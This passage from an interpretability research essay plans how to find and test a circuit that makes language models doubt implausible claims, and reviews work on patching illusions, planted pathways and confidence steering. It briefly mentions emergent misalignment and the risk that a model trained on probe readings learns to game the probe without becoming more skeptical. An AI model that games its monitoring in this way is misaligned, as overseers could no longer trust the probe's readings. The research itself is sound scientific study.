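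Replacing the slope component's activation with its average creates a different problem. The slope falls to 1, as it should, but confidence in the ordinary claim also falls. The numbers in the last column are exactly half of those for the intact model, so halving every logit would give the same result without involving plausibility. An entropy neuron or general damage to the model could do this. Replacing the activation with its value for ordinary claims avoids this ambiguity because it leaves confidence in the ordinary claim unchanged.

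Real results will be less tidy, because a component might affect only the step from very unlikely to impossible, or contribute to both the offset and the slope. The researchers should therefore report the change at each level as well as the fitted slope.

### When the model answers in its own words

People rarely ask a model to reply with "True" or "False". If a user says a dog had ninety puppies, the model might offer congratulations, ask whether the number is a typo, or explain how large litters usually are. No single token captures the difference between these replies.

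One solution is to calculate the log-probabilities of two fixed replies, "That sounds right" and "That can't be right", after each claim and use the difference in place of L. This keeps the measure continuous, but the model might never use either phrase, so the researchers should write several pairs of replies and check that all the pairs give similar results.

Another solution is to measure an internal direction instead of the output. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful advice makes it misbehave more widely. That behaviour is also spread over many tokens, so the researchers trace which heads affect a direction associated with it. Researchers studying skepticism could target the claim-confidence probe, but they would still have to check that changing the probe's direction changes what the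 model writes, because otherwise they would have explained only the probe.

They should also collect whole replies, perhaps 30 for each patched claim, and have people label each reply as accepting, questioning or rejecting the claim. Hedging needs a separate label. Mazzaccara and colleagues treat hedging words, declining to answer and numeric scores as three different ways of expressing uncertainty, and a patch could easily affect one but not the others. If patching makes the model write "might" more often but it still congratulates the dog's owner, its claim confidence has probably not changed much.

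### When the model reasons first

A model that reasons before it answers might write that no dog could carry ninety puppies. The doubt is then in the text as well as in the activations at the line break. Changing those activations afterwards may do little, because the model can still attend to that text. This may be why ablating the line break had no effect in Magistral.

The researchers could patch the line break before the model starts to reason and let it write new reasoning each time. This measures the total effect, including any effect on the reasoning, but it requires many samples because the reasoning will vary between runs even without a patch. They could also patch the line break while keeping one saved piece of reasoning fixed, which measures only the effect that doesn't pass through the written text. If the share is 60% with new reasoning and 10% with fixed reasoning, most of the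 effect of plausibility on confidence passes through what the model writes.

Choosing where to patch is also harder, because two pieces of reasoning rarely have the same length. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches groups of tokens instead of single ones. It compares patching the question's tokens, patching filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation, and patching both groups together. Filler tokens are worth testing for skepticism because the line break that stores Gemma's confidence is one of them. Researchers could patch the line break after the claim, then the line breaks within the reasoning, then all of them together. If only the combined patch removes the doubt, the model probably stores several copies of it, and a search that changed one token at a time would miss them.

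## How could a search report a circuit that is not there?

Probes and patches can give positive results in a model that has no skepticism circuit. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Copying a late enough activation from one run into another will change almost any answer, and a component that affects confidence may have nothing to do with plausibility. Researchers have met these problems when studying other behaviours, and most of the problems have a known control.

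### Readable but unused

Kumaran and colleagues' probes could read confidence from a token where interventions did nothing.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a clearer case. Qwen2.5-7B worked on problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c, and its activations clearly showed whether the first step was addition or subtraction. Quirke then added the direction that separates the two operations while the model wrote its answer, to switch it from addition to subtraction or the reverse. In 32 attempts at each switch, the model never gave the answer for the other operation. The true success rate could still be as high as 11%, and for one of the two switches the evidence is weaker because the added vector hardly changed the output. The same test on (a ± b) + c also gave no successes.

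Quirke cites two standard checks on probes. The first, the control task, comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019) and tests whether a probe has only memorised words. For claims about chilling drinks or baking cakes, researchers could give each word, such as "ice", "fire" or "freezer", a random plausibility rating that stays the same in every sentence, then train a second probe to predict these ratings. If the first probe is 90% accurate on the real ratings and the second is 85% accurate on the random ones, most of the first probe's success could come from recognising words.

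The second check is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It removes the information and tests whether the model behaves differently without it. Researchers train a probe, delete its direction v from each activation r, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Each deletion changes the activation to

r − [(r · v) / (v · v)] × v

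Deleting the direction v = (4, 0) changes the activation for washing hair with a rainbow from (2, 5) to (0, 5). The model then continues from the altered activations. If its response to the claim about ninety puppies is as skeptical as before, it wasn't using any linearly readable plausibility at that point. If the skepticism disappears, the researchers still need to delete the same number of random directions for comparison.

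### Perfect scores in late layers

An informal forum study examined how Llama-2-13b-chat responds to users who sound certain or uncertain. The author copied activations between the two kinds of prompt. Copying them at layers 20 to 39 restored a confident style with a perfect score of 1.0, and copying in the opposite direction induced an uncertain style with a score of 0.9. The author concluded that these layers contain a shared circuit for certainty.

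The model has 40 layers, numbered from 0, so this is the entire second half of the network. A perfect score near the end is also guaranteed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why in *Whose Effect Is It?* They define a complete cut as a set of activations through which every difference between two prompts must pass. One example is the last layer's output at the final token, such as the final colon in Gemma. Copying this output from one prompt to the other transfers the next-token prediction exactly, whether the prompts differ in certainty, language or a city's name. If the prompts have the same length, the activations at all positions in any single layer also form a complete cut.

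The forum study's control illustrates the problem. When the author repeated the experiment with formal and informal styles, the last 20 layers were again the important ones. Layer 39 scored at least 0.9 for certainty, uncertainty, formality and informality.

A patch at the start of the network is also guaranteed to transfer the whole difference in confidence. The claims about six and ninety puppies differ by one word, so copying that word's activation before the first layer is the same as changing the word. Only results between these two extremes can help locate a circuit. The table gives an invented example for a 40-layer model, showing how much of the difference each patch transfers.

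| Where the patch is applied | Number word | Line break after the claim | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the first layer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| layer 15 | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| layer 25 | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| layer 39 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Any property that affects the answer would produce both 100% figures. The 30% is a real finding, because the information doesn't have to pass through the line break. Researchers should also patch between prompts that differ in something irrelevant, such as politeness. If the same middle layers carry both differences equally well, they probably carry information about the prompt in general.

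### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

Copying one direction can create an effect that never occurs in the unmodified model, even though it seems more precise than copying a whole activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this happens in a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it were not always zero.

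An input of 1 therefore gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. If a researcher copies only the component along (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The patch reproduces the second run's output exactly, but it does so by changing the second number, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

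The same could happen with skepticism. A model might record plausibility in a direction that it doesn't use, and have another direction that would lower its confidence if anything activated it. Patching a mixture of the two would connect them, and the researcher would report a nonexistent path from plausibility to confidence.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences like one about John giving Mary a book. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas copying the layer's entire activation slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

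Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last test also rejects sound directions. In the tiny network, the third number does carry the input. But if a researcher removes the part of its direction that cannot affect the output and copies the rest, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, not 5. They also point out that the GPT-2 patch changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a large shift in the logits still matters, because several such components could together change the answer. The reply is persuasive about the test, but it explains less well why part of a layer had a large effect when the whole layer had almost none.

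Later studies suggest that the problem depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution, and they constructed examples in which this activates hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. They trained directions to change the model's answer in a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through those pathways.

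On the pronoun task, measuring the patched activation's distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. It worked better to keep every later neuron within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This test identified most of the false successes when single neurons had left their range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00), but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

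In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The rate was about 30% for one grammar test in Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had barred the trained direction from the part of the activation most likely to hold the real signal. So ordinary patching is probably safer than the planted examples suggest.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of a trained direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying involves no training, so it shows what the network itself does at that point. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete a movie review with "terrible" or "great". A trained direction in the last layer's output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole output did. The effects of separate parts of an activation roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest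 of the activation must have moved the answer the other way. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole output, instead of to produce the largest effect, most of the excess disappeared.

For skepticism, it would be safer to calculate the plausibility direction from the activations alone, as a difference of means, than to train it to change the model's answer. If copying the whole line-break activation lowers the log-odds of a claim by 1.5 and copying only the direction lowers them by 4, the researchers shouldn't attribute the extra 2.5 to the model.

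### Components that take over

Researchers call it self-repair when backup components make up for a removed one. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others showing that later components in a large model can have backup behaviour that starts only when an earlier component stops working.

Suppose component A lowers the log-odds of the ninety-puppy claim by 2. When a researcher removes A, component B, which is normally inactive, starts lowering them by 1.4. The log-odds rise by only 0.6, so A looks minor. This mainly causes researchers to miss a real circuit, but it can also lead to a false report. If the researcher keeps searching with A removed, B will look like the main source of doubt, even though it does nothing in the intact model.

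One control is to remove A while holding all later components at their values from the normal run. B then can't compensate, so the log-odds rise by the full 2. But this also blocks A's normal effects through later components, so it can underestimate A's importance. A second control is to remove components separately and together. In this example, removing A raises the log-odds by 0.6, removing B has no effect, and removing both raises them by 2. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate ones suggests a backup.

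### When the shortlist is wrong

Researchers may never test the important components if attribution patching, the fast estimate based on gradients, gives the wrong scores. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared the estimates with measured effects in a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. Reliable estimates would correlate with the measurements at close to 1. In five training runs, the correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three runs the components with higher scores tended to matter less.

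According to McCann, the gradient at a single point can be misleading, which is why Zhao and colleagues averaged theirs over five steps. For the function y = x², the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect of moving to x = 3 is also zero, but y actually changes by 9. Integrated gradients use the average gradient along the way, which is 3 here, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of 9.

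In the language model Pythia-70m, the measured effect of replacing a component with its average had a correlation of 0.05 with the estimates from ordinary attribution patching and 0.98 with those from integrated gradients with 32 steps. Integrated gradients must match the measured effect, apart from the error of dividing the path between the original value and the average into steps, so the 0.98 correlation checks the arithmetic and doesn't show that anyone has understood the component.

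These results come from one independent researcher and two very small models, and the Pythia comparison covers only six layers on a small sample of text. McCann also measured effects on the model's loss, which training pushes towards a minimum where gradients are small. A search for skepticism would measure the log-odds of "True" against "False". Training doesn't shrink the gradients of that measure in the same way, so the estimates may well be better. Researchers can check by exactly patching a random sample of low-scoring components. If some of them have large effects, the shortlist is unreliable.

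### Roles that fail in another prompt

A component can pass several tests and still not do what researchers think it does. Quirke tested attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. There were four tests:

1. Removing the heads damages performance on one kind of problem more than on others.
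2. A probe can read from the heads which problem or operation the prompt asks for.
3. Restoring a head's original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Moving the activation to another prompt makes the model perform the operation from the first one.

Qwen's heads for clock times seemed very promising. Removing the top five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other problems. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then moved this activation from a problem about adding times to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the first problem's answer rose by 1.209, as expected if the head carries the operation. But moving an activation from another subtraction problem raised the log-probability of that problem's answer by 1.338.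 The head was carrying general information about its prompt, and without this control it would have looked like a switch between addition and subtraction.

Across the three models, Quirke reports results on the fourth test for eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three. All eight failed it. Some had almost no effect, some moved the answer the wrong way, and the rest did no better than the controls.

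The fourth test may be too hard. To check this, Quirke used a known task vector, a direction that represents what the model should do. Adding it raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The method can therefore detect a transferable state in some conditions, but perhaps not when the state has to override a clear instruction. Quirke also ran the full test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and mostly on attention heads, so MLP layers or groups of components might still carry such a state.

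In the proposed search for skepticism, the donor claims from other families would provide both this transfer test and its control.

### How six published circuits fared

Even well-known circuits don't fully meet the usual definition of a circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned that definition into three statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research.

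The equivalence test checks whether the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. If so, each should score higher on about half of the prompts, and the researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks that the rest of the model no longer performs better on the prompts where the whole model does better. The minimality test checks for connections the circuit doesn't need by removing each one and comparing the effect with that of removing a connection the researchers had added at random.

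| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits built into small models | passed | passed | passed |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | failed | passed | passed |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | failed | failed | passed |
| Choosing the right name (Mary or John) | failed | failed | failed |
| Giving a war an end year after its start year | failed | failed | failed |

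The artificial circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. But none of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models was equivalent to its model. About half of the connections in the end-year circuit and about 20% of those in the name circuit were unnecessary. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a pass means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real difference.

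Still, the name and end-year circuits reproduced their models' behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. No discovered circuit in the study passed the equivalence test, so it would be unreasonable to reject a skepticism circuit for failing it. But a skepticism circuit should at least outperform random sets of components of the same size.

Removing a circuit and measuring the damage is not enough to confirm that it is real. For the name and end-year circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with those from another prompt did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations that way. Shi and colleagues did not see this when they set the activations to zero, so they attribute it partly to the choice of replacement prompts.

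### Doubt, tone, agreement or damage

Suppose the components are real, necessary and transferable. They could still carry something other than doubt about implausible claims.

A search can mistake a component that only softens the model's wording for one that causes doubt. A softer tone makes the model sound less sure whether it accepts or rejects a claim, while more doubt should make it less sure when it accepts the claim but more sure when it rejects it. Researchers can test for this by comparing the probabilities of four fixed replies: "That's definitely right", "That might be right", "That might be wrong" and "That's definitely wrong". A component that causes doubt should shift probability towards the last reply, while one that softens the tone should shift it towards the middle two.

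Agreement with the user needs a different control, because a model that becomes more willing to contradict people will also reject more implausible claims. The simplest control is to present each claim and its denial, such as "My neighbour's dog did not have ninety puppies", in separate prompts. Let L₁ be the log-odds of "True" for the claim and L₂ the log-odds for the denial. Then

belief = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

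agreement = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

Belief is positive when the model favours the claim over its denial. Agreement is positive when the model tends to accept whatever the user writes, but it also includes any general preference for the word "True". The table shows an invented example with two patches.

| | L₁ (claim) | L₂ (denial) | Belief | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −3 | 4 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
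| Patch that removes doubt | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch that increases agreement | −1 | 6 | −3.5 | 2.5 |

Both patches make the model more confident in the claim, so a researcher who tested only claims could conclude that either one removes skepticism, even though only the first changes belief. Testing the denials too would distinguish the patches, and would also reveal a component that responds to the combination of dogs and ninety puppies rather than to the claim.

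False reports of a circuit probably come most often from general damage, where an intervention hurts the model on many tasks, including the one being studied. Quirke found an attention head in Qwen that seemed to support arithmetic, but removing it lowered exact-answer accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 points on other problems. To rule out general damage, researchers should measure the effect on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the right form of a verb, and compare the intervention with a random change of the same size.

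### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Researchers can easily reinterpret a disappointing result after seeing it. For example, if a component doesn't affect claims about medicine, they might relabel it a "skepticism circuit for animals". They should therefore decide what would count as failure before they look at the claims they have set aside for testing.

Researchers should also show that their method can find a skepticism circuit when there is one. One way, based on Liu and Chen's planting technique, is to add an artificial component that lowers confidence in proportion to implausibility, then run the same search on the modified model. If the search misses the planted component, its failure to find a natural one is only weak evidence that none exists.

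If the search passes that check, any of these results should count against a proposed circuit (the thresholds are suggestions):

- Replacing its activations with those from ordinary claims reduces the slope by less than 20%.
- More than 5% of random sets of components of the same size reduce the slope as much.
- It has no measurable effect on claims about a subject that the researchers left out of the search.
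- Removing it changes agreement more than belief, or merely makes the model sound more certain whether it accepts or rejects a claim.
- More than half of its effect disappears when later neurons stay within their natural ranges.
- Removing it damages unrelated tasks as much as it reduces doubt, or leaves the model unable to recall what fire does to a drink.

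## What would a positive finding show, and what could be done with it?

A positive finding would show that a model's estimate of plausibility affects how far it trusts a claim. What else it would show depends on which tests the circuit passed. The strongest result would be that changing the circuit also changes what the model does, such as whether it checks a claim before acting on it. Even then, the model's doubts could be wrong.

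### Four grades of finding

The table lists the possible findings from weakest to strongest.

| Finding | What researchers could conclude | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility can be read from the activations | The model has the information | The model never uses it |
| Altering it changes the model's stated confidence in a claim | The model's reports depend on it for the claims tested | The effect is a shortcut for one subject |
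| The effect holds for new subjects and prompts | The model has a fairly general mechanism | The model states doubt but acts as if the claim were true |
| The effect also changes what the model does | The model's decisions depend on it | The decisions get no better |

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a dog had ninety puppies and asks it to order a bowl for each. The assistant might reply that such a litter is almost impossible, then order ninety bowls. It would have expressed doubt, but the doubt wouldn't have affected its decision. If strengthening the skepticism circuit made the assistant ask about the number before ordering, that would be evidence that the doubt can affect what the assistant does.

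### Confidence and the decision to answer

Nobody appears to have run this last test on claims of varying plausibility. The closest experiment, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tests whether a model's confidence in its own answer affects its decision to decline to answer. It used 1,000 factual questions, each with four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a less similar one and an unrelated one. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate".

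The experiment had four phases:

1. The model chose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled using another 1,000 questions so that it matched accuracy more closely.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers steered the model towards high or low confidence while it chose among the five options.
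4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, but steered only Gemma because steering requires access to a model's activations.

When GPT-4o could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of all questions when it had to answer every one. Its confidence in the first phase, before it could abstain, predicted which questions it would decline. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. Confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106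 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over a constant prediction.

The models differed in how they acted on their confidence:

| Model | Share of questions declined in phase 2 | Confidence at which it declined half the time in phase 2 | Threshold at which it declined half the time in phase 4, when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
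| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

A model that followed the phase 4 instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column. DeepSeek came close, but GPT-4o often declined even when its confidence was well above the threshold. The researchers therefore separate a model's confidence from the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The same distinction applies to claims. Two models could be equally doubtful about the ninety puppies, and only one of them might query the order.

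The confidence that models stated in words also predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, though it was worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A confidence signal can therefore be less accurate than another and still help predict what a model does.

### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstaining

To build the steering vectors, the researchers recorded Gemma's activations at the last token of the phase 2 prompt. They ranked questions by the margin

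m = highest confidence in a real option − confidence in abstaining

They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They selected 25 of the 75 questions with the highest margins and 25 of the 75 with the lowest, balancing how often Gemma had chosen each option number. The high-confidence vector was the average activation for the high-margin questions minus the average for the low-margin ones, and the low-confidence vector was the reverse. They scaled the vectors to 3% of the size of the residual stream, multiplied them by between 0.5 and 2, and added them to one layer at a time.

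On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate was 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through something in between. The researchers considered two possible mediators:

M₁ = change in the highest confidence in a real option − change in confidence in abstaining

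M₂ = probability of abstaining with steering − probability without steering, at the same confidence

The total effect of steering on the log-odds of abstaining was −0.82 per unit of steering. The path through M₁, which represents a change in confidence, accounted for −0.55 (67%), and the path through M₂, which represents a change in the decision rule, accounted for −0.22 (26%). A direct effect of −0.32 remained. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the model is logistic. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the share through M₁ to 71%.

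### Confidence or a tendency to abstain?

The steering vectors came from a task in which Gemma could abstain, so they may encode abstaining itself. The high and low groups of questions differed in average confidence in the answer (0.64 versus 0.29) and also in average confidence in abstaining (0.12 versus 0.27).

The researchers chose this task because steering vectors are supposed to come from the context in which they will be used. Gemma had chosen a real option on every question used to build the vectors, so the vectors don't simply contrast answering with abstaining. According to the mediation analysis, most of the effect comes from a shift in confidence rather than a new decision rule.

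This answer is only partly convincing, because M₁ includes the model's confidence in abstaining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. A vector that only raised the fifth option's probability would also work through M₁. It would even appear to lower confidence in the real options, because the five probabilities must add up to one. Without steering, Gemma's average probabilities were 0.37 for the best real option and 0.25 for abstaining. If a vector raised the probability of abstaining to 0.40 and kept the real options in the same proportions, the probability of the best real option would fall to about 0.30.

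A cleaner test would build the vector from the first phase, where abstaining was impossible, and apply it in the second. This might work, because Gemma's activations in the first phase predicted which questions it would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence. Some information relevant to abstaining is therefore present before the option appears, though the researchers don't know what all of it represents. For skepticism, the equivalent precaution is to find the plausibility direction using claims that require no action, then test it on tasks such as ordering the bowls.

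### Doubt about somebody else's answer

A model's internal confidence also seems to help it catch mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer correct or incorrect, and then answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

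The experiment most relevant to skepticism used wrong answers that Gemma hadn't written. GPT-4o wrote three for each of 1,929 questions, and the prompt called each one "the candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer | Accepted by Gemma | Gemma's average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 31% | 0.31 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 0.12 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 0.06 |

Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions. The experiment fills a gap in the earlier study of verbal confidence, where the model rated only answers labelled as its own. It also provides some of the best evidence that a model's confidence in other people's answers falls in steps as the answers become less plausible.

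Recall could explain much of this pattern. When Gemma replaced one of these wrong answers, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time, so it could usually produce the correct answer and could have compared the two. Researchers could check this by using only questions the model consistently gets wrong. If it still accepts a plausible wrong answer more readily than an unrelated one, it must be using something other than recall of the right answer.

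Kumaran and colleagues tested the causal role of the line break after the answer, where Gemma seems to store its confidence. When they hid the answer, Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. The answers in this test were Gemma's own, so the obvious next step is to swap activations between plausible and unrelated answers from the candidate.

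A further result shows why transfer to new subjects needs careful testing. The researchers trained probes at the line break to predict whether Gemma would accept an answer. A probe trained on trivia was barely better than chance on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (AUROC 0.587), but a probe trained on that task scored 0.934 on trivia. A researcher who tested only one direction could conclude that the signal is general or that it is specific to one task, depending on the direction.

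### Acting on doubt in the right cases

Doubt can change a model's behavior a lot without improving its decisions. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested nine reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on two sets of multi-step questions. The models could answer on their own or call a tool, such as search. Just before a model finished its reasoning, the researchers inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let it continue.

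The models used the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. The differences were between 53 and 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

To see whether these changes helped, the researchers recorded which problems each model could solve alone. They counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed, or switched to answering alone on one it had solved. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, and the median improvement over changing decisions at random was only 2 points. Whether the models followed the inserted sentence depended little on whether they needed help.

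The researchers supplied the doubt in this experiment, and it was unrelated to what the model knew, so doubt that arises inside a model might be better targeted. A model that fully obeyed the sentences would also change its decision on every problem where it could, so by construction it would score no better than random. Still, the result is a reason for caution about steering, which also adds doubt from outside the model.

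A study of skepticism should therefore measure which claims a model checks as well as how many. Suppose an assistant reads 100 claims, 20 of them false, and checks none. After researchers strengthen the proposed circuit, it checks 30. Checking 30 claims at random would catch about 6 false ones. If the assistant catches 7, the intervention has made it more cautious but hardly better at picking out false claims. If it catches 18, the circuit is directing its checks toward false claims.

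### What a strong finding would leave open

Even a very accurate skepticism circuit wouldn't show that the claims a model doubts are false, because the share of its doubts that are correct also depends on how many of the claims it reads are false. Suppose the circuit makes a model doubt 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. In an encyclopedia with 20 false claims among 1,000, the model would doubt 16 false claims and 49 true ones, so about three quarters of its doubts would be mistaken. On a forum where half of 1,000 claims were false, it would doubt 400 false claims and 25 true ones, so 94% of its doubts would be correct.

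It is also unclear whether such a finding would show that a model has beliefs, because philosophers disagree about what belief requires. On representational accounts, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides reasoning and action. A skepticism circuit would then be relevant evidence, particularly if it affected decisions. On dispositional accounts, belief is a pattern in what someone says, does and infers across many situations, so finding a circuit matters less than whether the model behaves consistently.

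Language models have trouble meeting either standard because their treatment of a claim can change with the request. Slocum and colleagues' finetuned model, for example, applied the inverse cube law in one task and rejected it in another. A person who did this might be pretending in one of the tasks, but with a model it is hard to say which response would be the pretence. A positive finding would justify saying that a model treats a claim as doubtful in the contexts tested. To speak of belief in a fuller sense, researchers would also need to show that the doubt persists when the wording, task and role change, and that the model draws the appropriate conclusions from it. A model that doubts the claim about ninety puppies should also doubt that the owner needs ninety bowls.

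Finding a circuit in one model also would not show that other models have it. Kumaran and colleagues found similar results for error detection in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which suggests that the same function can appear in different model families. But the components may differ, as they did between Qwen and Llama in Zhao and colleagues' study of overconfidence. Researchers would have to repeat the search in each model, and probably again after each major round of training.

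### Uses for a skepticism circuit

One use would be to detect doubt that a model doesn't voice. Kumaran and colleagues found signs of such doubt in Gemma's activations. When Gemma accepted one of its own wrong answers as correct, it still changed the answer 27% of the time on the next attempt. A probe of its activations at the line break predicted which answers it would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the best prediction from its behaviour.

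A similar probe for claims could read activations at the end of each sentence in a document and send the most doubtful sentences to a search tool or a person. For a single claim, it may be easier to ask the model, since the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma would accept or reject the answer when asked. The probe would be more useful for long documents, where asking about every sentence would be slow, and for models that tend to agree with users regardless of their internal estimates.

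Developers could also try to correct excessive trust by strengthening the circuit, perhaps only while a model reads unverified text such as web pages. They would need to check that the model still distinguishes good claims from bad ones, because Zhao and colleagues' interventions sometimes improved calibration by making confidence nearly constant. Using the probe to trigger a search, without changing the model's computation, would probably be safer. If the probe is wrong, the model wastes a search, whereas a badly chosen intervention could distort how the model interprets everything it reads.

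A third use would be to check whether training has weakened a model's skepticism. Training a model to be agreeable, for example, might make it accept more of what users say. Developers could measure the slope and the probe's estimate of plausibility on the same claims before and after each stage of training. If the slope falls but the estimate still separates ordinary claims from impossible ones, the model has probably kept the information but stopped using it. If the estimate has deteriorated too, the model has probably lost some of the information. Developers would have to fit a new probe at each stage, because training can change the direction that represents plausibility without removing the information. They should also avoid training the model to produce good probe readings, since it could learn to produce them without becoming more skeptical.

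### Too little doubt and too much

Anyone who can strengthen a skepticism circuit can also weaken it, and the abstention experiment shows how easily a model's caution can change. The strongest steering added a vector only about 6% as large as the residual stream. Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and 93% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but because it answered many more questions, these rates imply that wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions. People with access to a model's weights could similarly weaken its doubt about claims, making it easier to deceive with false documents.

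Strengthening the circuit too much would make the model dismiss true surprises, including real news. In the drinks example, if we start from the average human ratings, doubling the slope leaves the ice claim at 92% but lowers the snow claim from 46% to about 6%, even though chilling a drink with snow is unusual but possible.

Evidence would then have less effect on the model's conclusion. Suppose the user produces a photo that is ten times as likely if the snow claim is true as if it is false. The photo should raise a confidence of 46% to about 89%, but a confidence of 6% to only about 39%. The model would still reject a true claim after seeing good evidence for it. Developers should therefore test any change to the circuit on surprising true claims as well as false ones, both with and without supporting evidence.

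### What a null result would mean

If researchers find no skepticism circuit, the model may not respond to plausibility, it may spread the computation over many components, or the method may have failed. These explanations have different consequences, so a report of only "no circuit found" would be hard to use.

| Check | Model doesn't respond to plausibility | Computation is spread out | Method is inadequate |
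|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's answers become more doubtful as claims become less plausible? | No, with any reasonable prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Does the search find an artificial circuit planted in the model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does removing many components together reduce the slope? | There is no slope to reduce | Yes, usually gradually | Unclear |

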